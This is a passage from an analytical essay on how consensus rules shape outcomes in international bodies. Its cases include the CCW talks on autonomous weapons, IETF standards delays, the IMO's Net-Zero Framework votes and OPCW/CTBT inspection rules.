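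The formal objections at Antalya were also only part of the blocking. More than 130 countries had wanted the text to restate the commitment they made in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger language, which helped to remove that wording before the closing session. The final draft recalled the Dubai outcome without naming fossil fuels, so the EU and its allies had to block in public.

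The EU could tolerate the default outcome because the Dubai agreement remained in force. Countries could still adopt separate decisions, including one on adaptation to climate change. But Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* describes the harm to African countries. A promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 still stands, but governments have not agreed on the baseline for measuring it. Countries that need the money have more to lose from another year of delay than those that would provide it.

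### Would voting protect small states better?

Many governments see consensus as a protection for small states. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, writes in *After MC14* that members treat consensus as a guarantee of "inclusiveness, legitimacy and equality". In Yaoundé he heard many complaints about delay and blockage but no arguments for abandoning consensus. Ministers tended to blame the way members use it, including late consultation and unwillingness to compromise.

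The argument for consensus is strongest when a large member wants to impose a rule. The sponsors of a proposal need just over half of the votes under a simple majority, but under consensus they must satisfy or silence every objector. Steinberg shows that they sometimes can, but they would have to pressure far fewer governments under majority rule.

Small states would do even worse if votes depended on economic size. Beder writes that the United States originally preferred weighted voting in GATT, but recognised that it would deter many countries from joining. If votes had been proportional to GDP in the early years, the United States could have won every simple majority vote alone.

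Under majority voting, with one vote each, developing countries could outvote the United States and Europe to adopt a new rule. Beder argues that GATT switched from majority voting to consensus in 1959 to stop them from taking control. Goldstein and Sykes instead describe consensus as GATT's practice from the start, and connect it with governments' reluctance to give an international body too much power. Whatever the original motive, consensus has protected rich countries from being outvoted by poor ones.

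But winning such a vote might not help the majority much. A hundred developing countries could vote to end American farm subsidies, but they could not make Congress comply. They would still need to offer the United States something or threaten it with a loss, as they do under consensus. A small state that mainly wants to avoid new obligations therefore has good reason to prefer consensus, while one that wants large members to change their policies has less to gain from either rule.

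## How does consensus affect the speed and content of what is agreed?

Even when every member eventually accepts an agreement under consensus, finding a text that nobody opposes may take longer, and that text may be weaker or vaguer than the one most members wanted. The best measurements of delay come from standards organisations, and the talks on autonomous weapons show in unusual detail how a text loses content.

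### When waiting helps and when it doesn't

A committee that delays its decision may find a better design in the meantime. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, uses a model to separate this useful delay from wasteful delay. Each member sponsors a technology, pays a cost to take part in each round, and may improve its proposal. The member with the best proposal then makes an offer, which can include concessions such as cheap patent licences, and the standard passes only if everyone accepts.

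The committee should stop when the drawbacks of another round would outweigh the likely improvement. In the model, it stops at that point if the winner gains no more than the others or can compensate them without waste. Otherwise, the members hold out too long.

Suppose two firms could agree today on firm A's design, which is worth 10 to each, but firm B would have to pay A a royalty of 3. One more round would cost each firm 1, raise the standard's value to each by 0.5, and give both an equal chance of winning the royalty.

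- If they agree now, A gets 13 and B gets 7, for a total of 20.
- If they wait, each expects 10.5 − 1 = 9.5, for a total of 19.

They should agree now, but B will refuse unless A makes up the difference of 2.5. If A can cut the royalty by that amount, they settle today, and A still gets 10.5. But suppose A can offer only a technical compromise in which it loses two units for every unit B gains. A would have to give up 5, which is more than the 3.5 it would lose by waiting, so the firms negotiate for another round and lose one unit between them.

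Without the royalty, B would accept A's design immediately. If another round added 2 to the standard's value instead of 0.5, both firms would be right to wait.

### Eight more months for an internet standard

Simcoe tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. People from private companies made up about half of participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe's 2010 manuscript of the article covers 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups, of which 2,601 were revised at least once.

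He measured commercial conflict with his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before a draft first appeared. He reasoned that companies have more to win or lose from a standard than academics do.

Simply comparing groups that have many companies with groups that have few could mislead, because companies may be drawn to more complicated technology. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards, such as experimental designs and advice on implementation. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them. A slow chair or a difficult subject should delay both kinds of document, whereas commercial conflict should delay only the standards.

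Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison group. Company participation in the groups grew by about 30 percentage points, so a typical standard took about eight months longer.

The estimated effect falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that authors moved controversial standards into the unendorsed category. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were introducing new products.

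The evidence on concessions is weaker. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer relative to the comparison group, possibly because these authors had less to offer large companies. But when standards from the same working group are compared, the difference shrinks to three months and is no longer statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that commercial conflict slows down a body that seeks consensus. It does not show how much faster the IETF would have been with voting, because all the documents came from one organisation with one decision rule. The IETF also requires only rough consensus, so the results may understate the delay in a body where one objection can stop a text.

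### Waiting for the other side to give up

In Simcoe's model, members can offer concessions. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) considers what happens if they can't. Two sponsors each know how good their own proposal is but not the other's, and they remain deadlocked until one gives up, which economists call a war of attrition. A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal tends to win.

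A small version of the model shows what this costs. Suppose the quality *q* of each proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Winning is worth *vq* to a sponsor, losing is worth nothing, and each month of deadlock costs each sponsor 1. In equilibrium, a sponsor gives up after this many months:

*v* × (−*q* − ln(1 − *q*))

If *v* is 12, a sponsor whose proposal has quality 0.5 holds out for 2.3 months, and one whose proposal has quality 0.8 holds out for 9.7 months. The average deadlock lasts *v*/6, or two months, and doubles if *v* doubles.

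The sponsors could flip a coin instead of waiting, as the IETF once did over HTTP/2. A coin flip selects a proposal with an average quality of 0.5, whereas waiting selects the better one, with an average of 0.67. Waiting raises the winner's average gain from 6 to 8, but the sponsors lose 4 between them over two months of deadlock, so they would be better off with the coin. Users benefit from the better standard and lose nothing from the deadlock. If a standard of quality *q* is worth *uq* to them, waiting is better overall only if *u* is greater than 12.

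Farrell and Simcoe also conclude that an immediate random choice can be better or worse than a war of attrition. Their result is theoretical, and Simcoe's IETF data do not measure whether the better proposals won.

### The least enthusiastic member

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal studied how governments manage fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. In 1980 he proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". According to this law, if a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

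Consensus limits what the parties can agree, but as in the earlier example with one veto holder, the limit may be higher than what the least enthusiastic party wants. Governments can go beyond the limit if they offer the reluctant party something on another issue or threaten it with a loss, as the United States and the European Community did to close the Uruguay Round.

Negotiators can also choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. This gives them an agreed text but leaves the disagreement unsettled, and it is likely to return when somebody has to apply the text. Such wording can be useful if positions change in the meantime or if work on other points can go ahead, but it can also let the same dispute hold up a body for years.

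### Ten years of careful wording

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems show both effects. Once a person activates such a weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and the most recent dates from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so "any single country can thwart an agreement", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

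The parties have set the task of the talks in a series of mandates. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the first mandate. The 2021 and 2023 wording is in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025).

| Year | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Informal meetings "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2016 | A formal Group of Governmental Experts takes over |
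| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years |

The product became more definite, going from a discussion to measures, then elements and finally an instrument, but the parties never agreed whether it would be legally binding. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, calls the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted either could work on the same draft.

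The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on its draft for three years. The draft, *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the proviso that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so a government could accept a paragraph provisionally and still use it as leverage later. Support for starting negotiations still grew. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Of these, 66 were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, just over half of all its parties.

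The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what had disappeared from the text because states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- international law other than humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict;
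- ethical considerations;
- the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but it still considered the shortened report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

During the 2025 talks, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to achieve consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

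### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what came next. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The United States and Russia had said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

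Other governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, says China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. It lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France and Germany were among the 44 states behind a joint working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on the expert group's work. This may be because a government could back the group's draft without wanting the result to be binding.

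In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. They wanted a draft protocol by the end of the negotiations, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the question, then suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

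| | Seven countries' proposal | Schialer's draft | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Negotiate | Elaborate, by consensus |
| Product | A protocol | A protocol | An instrument |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Binding on states that join | Undecided |
| Deadline for a draft | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed enough to trace the changes from draft to draft.

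A clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates still dispute. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The wording then changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with binding and non-binding elements but without that presumption.

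At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft text at UN talks on "killer robots" still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

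Delegates told one another that the Russian negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the Russians were committed, like the government in the earlier example that had promised its parliament not to give way. Diplomats also told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a way to reach consensus. This fits Underdal's law, since the last changes removed words that the least enthusiastic party objected to.

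The adopted mandate leaves open whether the future instrument will be binding. Anews, a Turkish news site, reported that the experts are to recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a protocol. Any such recommendation would return to the parties, who decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", while Løvold concluded that the opponents had got what they wanted. The mandate's wording is consistent with both views.

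The result still went further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. Opponents may have accepted this because the alternative could have been worse for them. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March that the expert group's chair saw a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the parties could not agree. The majority also had reason to settle, because without a new mandate the talks under the convention would have had no agreed task after 2026.

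On 29 October, a few weeks before the word "negotiations" was dropped under the consensus rule, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted to call on the parties to advance to negotiations on an instrument. The difference gives some idea of how much the consensus rule mattered. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, nine abstentions and five votes against, from Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

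The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly has more members than the convention, and its resolution is not binding, so a government could vote for it with little consequence. The resolution also called for "an instrument" rather than a protocol. The vote is therefore good evidence that the consensus rule kept the majority from getting the word "negotiate", but not that 163 governments would have accepted a binding treaty.

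Disputes about procedure took up time as well. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and the organisers cancelled several formal meetings. Nakamitsu regretted that such disagreements had also prevented the parties from reviewing how they apply the existing rules.

### What consensus is supposed to give in return

Supporters of consensus say it brings out more information, because members have to listen to objectors they could otherwise outvote. The models of standards committees give this claim some theoretical support, since delay can lead to a better proposal. But Simcoe cautions that the gain in quality may be small if members reach agreement by cramming everybody's demands into one design. His data measure how long standards took, not how good they were.

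Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, explains that accredited standards bodies owe much of their legitimacy to an open consensus process. Because of this process, companies deciding whether to use a standard can in principle expect it to have broad support and reasonable quality. He adds that there is little evidence on the economic effect of a standards body's endorsement. One study found that patents received more citations from other patents after a standards body endorsed the technologies they covered. This suggests that endorsement matters, but the study did not compare consensus with voting.

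The consensus rule also helped keep information out of the weapons talks. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024, Russia would agree to confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers' participation. The parties held the meeting informally instead.

The second claim is that more members carry out a decision if all of them have accepted it. Maggi and Morelli's model gives a reason to expect this in bodies that cannot enforce their decisions. The losing governments' reaction to the Office Open XML vote is also consistent with the claim, but that is one case, and they were also unhappy with how ISO had handled the process.

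High compliance with consensus decisions would be weak evidence for the claim, because weak rules are easy to follow. Suppose a weak rule reduces the harm from a type of weapon by 10 per cent in every country, and a strict one reduces it by 50 per cent in the countries that accept it. If those countries account for 30 per cent of the harm, the strict rule prevents 15 per cent of the total, which is more than the weak rule's 10 per cent, but if they account for only 10 per cent, it prevents just 5 per cent. For autonomous weapons, which rule would do more good depends heavily on whether the main producers take part, and several of them oppose binding rules.

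Finally, consensus may make members that fear being outvoted less likely to leave a body, but the majority may leave instead if one member keeps blocking it. Belgium warned before the conference that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention, and Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

Withdrawals are hard to attribute to a voting rule. Some European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines, which was negotiated outside the convention, but Reuters links their departure to threats from Russia. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare withdrawals from consensus and majority bodies that make similar demands on their members. The evidence here consists of individual cases, some of which support the claim and some of which contradict it.

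## Can a body escape a block by voting or by negotiating elsewhere?

When one member keeps objecting, the others can vote, leave the objector out of the count, treat silence as acceptance, or go ahead with whoever is willing. Each remedy takes away the objector's right to block but doesn't make it cooperate, so these remedies work best when the decision is useful without the objector's cooperation.

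### Voting when consensus fails

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards for the UN's food and health agencies, may vote on a standard only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. The standard then needs more than half of the votes cast. In July 2012, after years of deadlock, the Commission voted on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. It adopted limits for residues in meat by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

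The European Union, China and Russia had opposed the limits and kept their restrictions after the vote. Russia tightened its controls and stopped importing American meat in early 2013. Codex standards are voluntary, but the WTO presumes that national rules that follow them comply with its food safety agreement. A government with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically. The vote therefore gave exporters a better legal argument but did not open those markets.

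An earlier vote had a similar result. In 1995 the Commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada later won WTO cases against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, but the EU accepted trade sanctions rather than lift the ban.

Since 2012 Codex has kept voting as a last resort. In 2015 it left limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yield, on hold because members still disagreed. In 2023 it voted to adopt limits for zilpaterol, a drug similar to ractopamine, by a much wider margin. Its principles also allow it to avoid a vote when members agree on the level of health protection but some object on other grounds. Those members can decline to accept a standard without preventing its adoption.

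### Agreement in the shadow of a vote

The possibility of a vote can change a negotiation even if nobody is outvoted. In the Council of the European Union, national ministers pass most laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Yet ministers contest few of these decisions. In *When and Why the EU Council of Ministers Votes Explicitly* (2006), Hayes-Renshaw, van Aken and Wallace found that ministers usually agreed without recorded opposition between 1994 and 2004.

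The Council still works differently than it would under unanimity. In the earlier example, a proposer that wanted 10 had to settle for 4 because a member that wanted 2 held a veto. Suppose a majority that wants 10 can now adopt it by vote, but would give up two units to avoid open dissent. It offers 8, and the reluctant member accepts because it prefers 8 to 10. The minutes show agreement without opposition in both cases, but the outcome is twice as strict when a vote is available.

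We cannot tell from the Council's record how often this happens. Governments that expect to lose may join the majority in return for a small concession, and the chair can delay a vote until there is enough support. The few recorded no votes therefore understate how much governments disagree.

An outvoted government may also ignore the decision. In September 2015 the Council voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary challenged the decision in the EU's Court of Justice and lost, but still took nobody under the scheme. The EU has courts and, unlike most international bodies, can impose fines.

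### Leaving out one member

Consensus minus one keeps the consensus rule but ignores the objection of the member that the decision is about. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, introduced it in January 1992 for clear, gross and uncorrected violations of its commitments. The other members may take political steps outside the territory of the state concerned. They used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia and have not used it to suspend a member since.

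The rule stops a government from blocking action against itself, but a single ally can still block it, so two members can protect each other. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members could not have suspended Russia under this rule without the agreement of Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory.

### Treating silence as acceptance

A treaty amendment can also fail because governments never get round to ratifying it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, deals with this through tacit acceptance, under which an adopted amendment binds every party that does not opt out, unless enough parties object by a deadline.

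The IMO uses this procedure for MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Article 16, as reproduced in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment. Tacit acceptance then applies to changes to the annexes, which contain the technical rules, unless the committee chooses explicit acceptance when it adopts the text.

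| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of silence | Counts as acceptance | Does not count |
| What acceptance takes | At least ten months without enough objections | Acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage |
| What stops the amendment | Objections from one-third of the parties, or from parties with half of the tonnage | Too few acceptances, by number or by tonnage |
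| Whom it binds | All parties except those that opt out | Only the parties that accept |

Under either procedure, the amendment enters into force six months after acceptance, so tacit acceptance takes at least 16 months in all. It works well for routine changes. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records one that the parties had until 1 February 2005 to oppose. None objected, and the change took effect that August.

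The tonnage test gives a few countries much more power than their number suggests, because shipowners often register their ships in countries other than their own. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have 46.5 per cent of the world's deadweight tonnage, a measure of how much ships can carry, according to an expert quoted by ENGINE. MARPOL uses gross tonnage, which measures a ship's volume, so the comparison is approximate. To block an amendment under tacit acceptance, the three would need allies with about another 3.5 per cent, and all of them would have to object in time.

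Explicit acceptance would make blocking much easier. According to Thommessen's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the parties to Annex VI, which covers air pollution, have 97 per cent of the world's tonnage. Without the three largest registries, only about 50.5 per cent would remain, so those three could stop an amendment by doing nothing unless almost every other party accepted it.

### The Net-Zero Framework

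The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework would set two limits on the greenhouse gases that ships' fuel emits per unit of energy, and tighten both over time. Ships would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries with the transition.

Supporters of stronger rules made a large concession before the vote by giving up a levy on every tonne of emissions to seek wider agreement. More than 60 countries, with just over half of the global fleet, had backed the levy. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) cites an analysis by the Swiss Commodity Trading Association, which thought that these countries probably had enough votes to win. Researchers at University College London estimated that the compromise would bring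 emissions only 10 per cent below their 2008 level by 2030, short of the IMO's own target of at least 20 per cent.

Saudi Arabia called a vote anyway in April 2025. The committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, and 25 countries abstained, including Pacific islands that wanted a stronger measure. The concession did not produce consensus, but it may have won votes. China and Brazil, which had supported an alternative to the levy, voted in favour.

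The framework still had to be adopted, which required two yes votes for every no. The 63 supporters could have outvoted 31 opponents, but not the 16 opponents and 25 abstainers if they had all voted no. Supporters also needed a comfortable margin because countries that lost the vote could still object afterwards.

The United States had left the April talks before the vote. Its merchant fleet is too small to come close to the tonnage threshold alone. An opt-out would not have addressed its complaint about higher prices for American consumers, because foreign-flagged ships carry much of US trade. It could get what it wanted only by changing how other governments voted.

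*Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that, before the adoption meeting in October, the United States warned that countries backing the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees or visa restrictions on ships' crews. Unlike a threat to block the proposal, these threats gave other governments a reason not to support it. A contested vote would show which governments had supported it, whereas under consensus supporters can stay silent.

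At the meeting, the United States and its allies also tried to replace tacit with explicit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the draft based its fixed dates on the 16-month timetable. Explicit acceptance would have left the draft's entry into force uncertain, and some requirements might have applied retroactively. The committee nearly voted on the change but did not, because Saudi Arabia called for a vote to adjourn.

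The committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. Adjournment needed only a simple majority of 54 votes. China, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay, while Greece and Cyprus broke with other EU countries and abstained, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*.

The adjournment may have saved the framework from defeat. If only the 49 countries that opposed the delay had voted to adopt the framework, 25 no votes would have been enough to block it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) suggests that supporters could regard the delay as a victory because a failed vote would have killed the measure.

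It is hard to tell how many governments changed sides because of the threats. UCL's researchers initially treated the changes as evidence that American pressure had worked. In their later review, carried in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, they still considered US and Saudi pressure central but said the full explanation was hard to establish. Several governments had their own doubts about a fund under MARPOL, so some might have supported a delay without any threat.

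### Another year without a decision

The framework regained support in spring 2026. World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* reports UCL's count of countries' positions at the meeting that spring. Fifty-nine countries favoured using the framework as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for the delay. Another 24 backed a proposal from Argentina and others that had no carbon price or fund, and seven backed a proposal from Japan.

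A majority of this size still did not guarantee adoption. If the two groups did not overlap and all 31 countries voted against, supporters would need 62 votes. Supporters also could not count on the major registries. Panama had voted for the framework in 2025 but then joined Argentina and Liberia in seeking a version without a fund. The Marshall Islands had pushed for adoption with other Pacific islands but did not sign the other islands' 2026 submissions.

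In November, an IMO working group spent a week on the framework without agreeing on a text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and produced a summary, but some countries objected to the group formally recognising it, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Although the IMO can adopt treaty amendments by vote, objections still held up the preparatory work.

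The committee then met from 30 November to 4 December. PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026) reported that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez asked in his opening address for a measure "agreed by all". The committee did not hold the special session at which it could have adopted the framework. It approved a new text that weakens the measures agreed in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

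That text did not settle whether countries would adopt the original framework or an alternative. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reported that an alternative would need approval in April 2027 and adoption in October. Under Article 16, the IMO must circulate an amendment at least six months before considering it, so a substantial change starts a new six-month wait. Tacit acceptance would take another 16 months, so the alternative could enter into force in February 2029 at the earliest. Ships might first have to meet the fuel standard in 2030, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*.

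The voting rule allowed the majority to approve the framework over Saudi Arabia's objection, which would have blocked it under a strict consensus rule. But the rule could not protect members of that majority from American retaliation, or ensure that the countries where most ships are registered would cooperate. The United States had no legal right to stop the framework, but its power over other governments gave it something close to a de facto veto.

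Some governments may now act outside the IMO. The EU already charges ships for emissions and regulates their fuel on voyages to and from its ports. Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* predicted that other regions would introduce similar systems if the global talks remained stuck. Shipowners would then face different rules in different ports. Tuvalu has threatened to take its case to international courts. The courts could clarify what governments owe countries exposed to climate change, but they could not adopt the framework for the IMO.

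### Agreements without the objectors

Members that cannot persuade an objector can make an agreement among themselves, either within the existing organisation or in a separate treaty. They lose less by leaving the objector out if they can benefit from the agreement without its participation.

| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | What their absence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO interim appeal arrangement, 2020 | About 50 members, including the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and Japan | Members including the United States and India | Disputes with them can still end without a binding ruling |
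| Landmine treaty, 1997 | About 160 countries | Countries including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan | Some of the largest stockpiles remain outside the ban |
| Cluster munition treaty, 2008 | About 110 countries | Countries including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel | Major producers and users are not bound |

The interim appeal arrangement replaces the WTO's blocked Appellate Body for disputes between participants. It relies on an arbitration provision already in the WTO's rules, so it did not need the consent of the whole membership. Three arbitrators hear an appeal, and their award binds the parties without adoption by the other members, so neither the losing side nor the United States can block it.

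But the arrangement does not help a participant whose dispute is with an outsider. When the EU won a case against Indonesia over its export ban on nickel ore in 2022, Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The EU had changed its law the previous year so that it could impose trade sanctions in this situation. A smaller member may be unable to make such a threat.

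The landmine treaty grew out of frustration with the CCW, the forum that later handled autonomous weapons. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they completed the text in Oslo in September 1997. Their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before key obligations applied. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

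The United States could have blocked the text in the CCW until it got these exceptions, but in Oslo it could only stay out. The treaty was therefore stricter, but did not bind some of the countries whose participation mattered most. Parties have still destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and each country that clears its land protects its own people whether or not Russia joins. A partial ban is therefore more useful than an appeal system that one side of a dispute has not accepted.

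The absence of major powers can also make it harder to keep members. Russia, which is not a party to the landmine treaty, has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty over the Russian threat, as the ban restricted their defences but not Russia's.

The cluster munition treaty also came from separate negotiations. Countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed in 2006 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Norway then launched talks outside the CCW, and countries adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. In 2011, the United States and others sought a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. American officials argued that it would cover countries with most of the world's stockpiles. About 50 countries, many of them parties to the new treaty, opposed it because it would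 have permitted weapons that the treaty bans. The CCW countries did not reach consensus, so those outside the treaty did not have to accept even the weaker rules.

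## What can a veto stop in bodies that inspect or assess?

A body that inspects whether countries comply with a treaty has to decide whether to inspect, what the results mean, who may read them and what to do about them. A member may be able to block one of these decisions but not the others.

### Two rules for starting an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article IX of the convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's director-general must notify the country being inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

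The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If they are still debating when the time runs out, the inspection goes ahead.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, because three-quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75. The requesting country and the country it suspects may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by supporting it, abstaining or staying away.

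The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. A country that suspects another of a nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote yes. Any 22 members can therefore stop the inspection without voting no. The two countries concerned have no vote here either, and if both are on the Council, 20 of the other members are enough to stop it.

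Suppose that about a third of each Council wants an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains. The chemical weapons inspection goes ahead because only about 14 members vote against it, while the test-ban inspection fails with 17 votes in favour.

A test-ban inspection needs the Council's approval to start, but it then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop it, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to implement the treaty. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the Council then has 72 hours to vote. The inspectors need further approval from the Council to drill for evidence underground or to stay longer than 60 days.

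| Decision | Vote required | Members needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a chemical weapons challenge inspection | None, unless the Council votes to stop it | 31 of 41, all voting against |
| Start a test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | 22, by not voting yes |
| Continue it after the progress report | None, unless the Council votes to stop it | 26, all voting against |
| Drill | 26 of 51 in favour | 26, by not voting yes |
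| Extend it by up to 70 days | 26 of 51 in favour | 26, by not voting yes |

The test-ban figures apply when all 51 members can vote. Ending the inspection early takes 26 votes, so an abstention helps the inspectors. Approving drilling also takes 26 votes, so 26 members can prevent it by voting no or abstaining. If 26 members abstained on both questions, the inspectors could stay but could not drill.

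### Why these rules remain untested

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The right to request one may deter violations, since a government that hides chemical weapons cannot count on friends on the Council to protect it. But governments may also be reluctant to make a request, because they have to explain their suspicion, which could expose their intelligence sources, and the Council can consider charging them for some of the costs if they abused the right. We therefore can't judge how well the rule works from the lack of requests, and the same is true of a veto that nobody casts.

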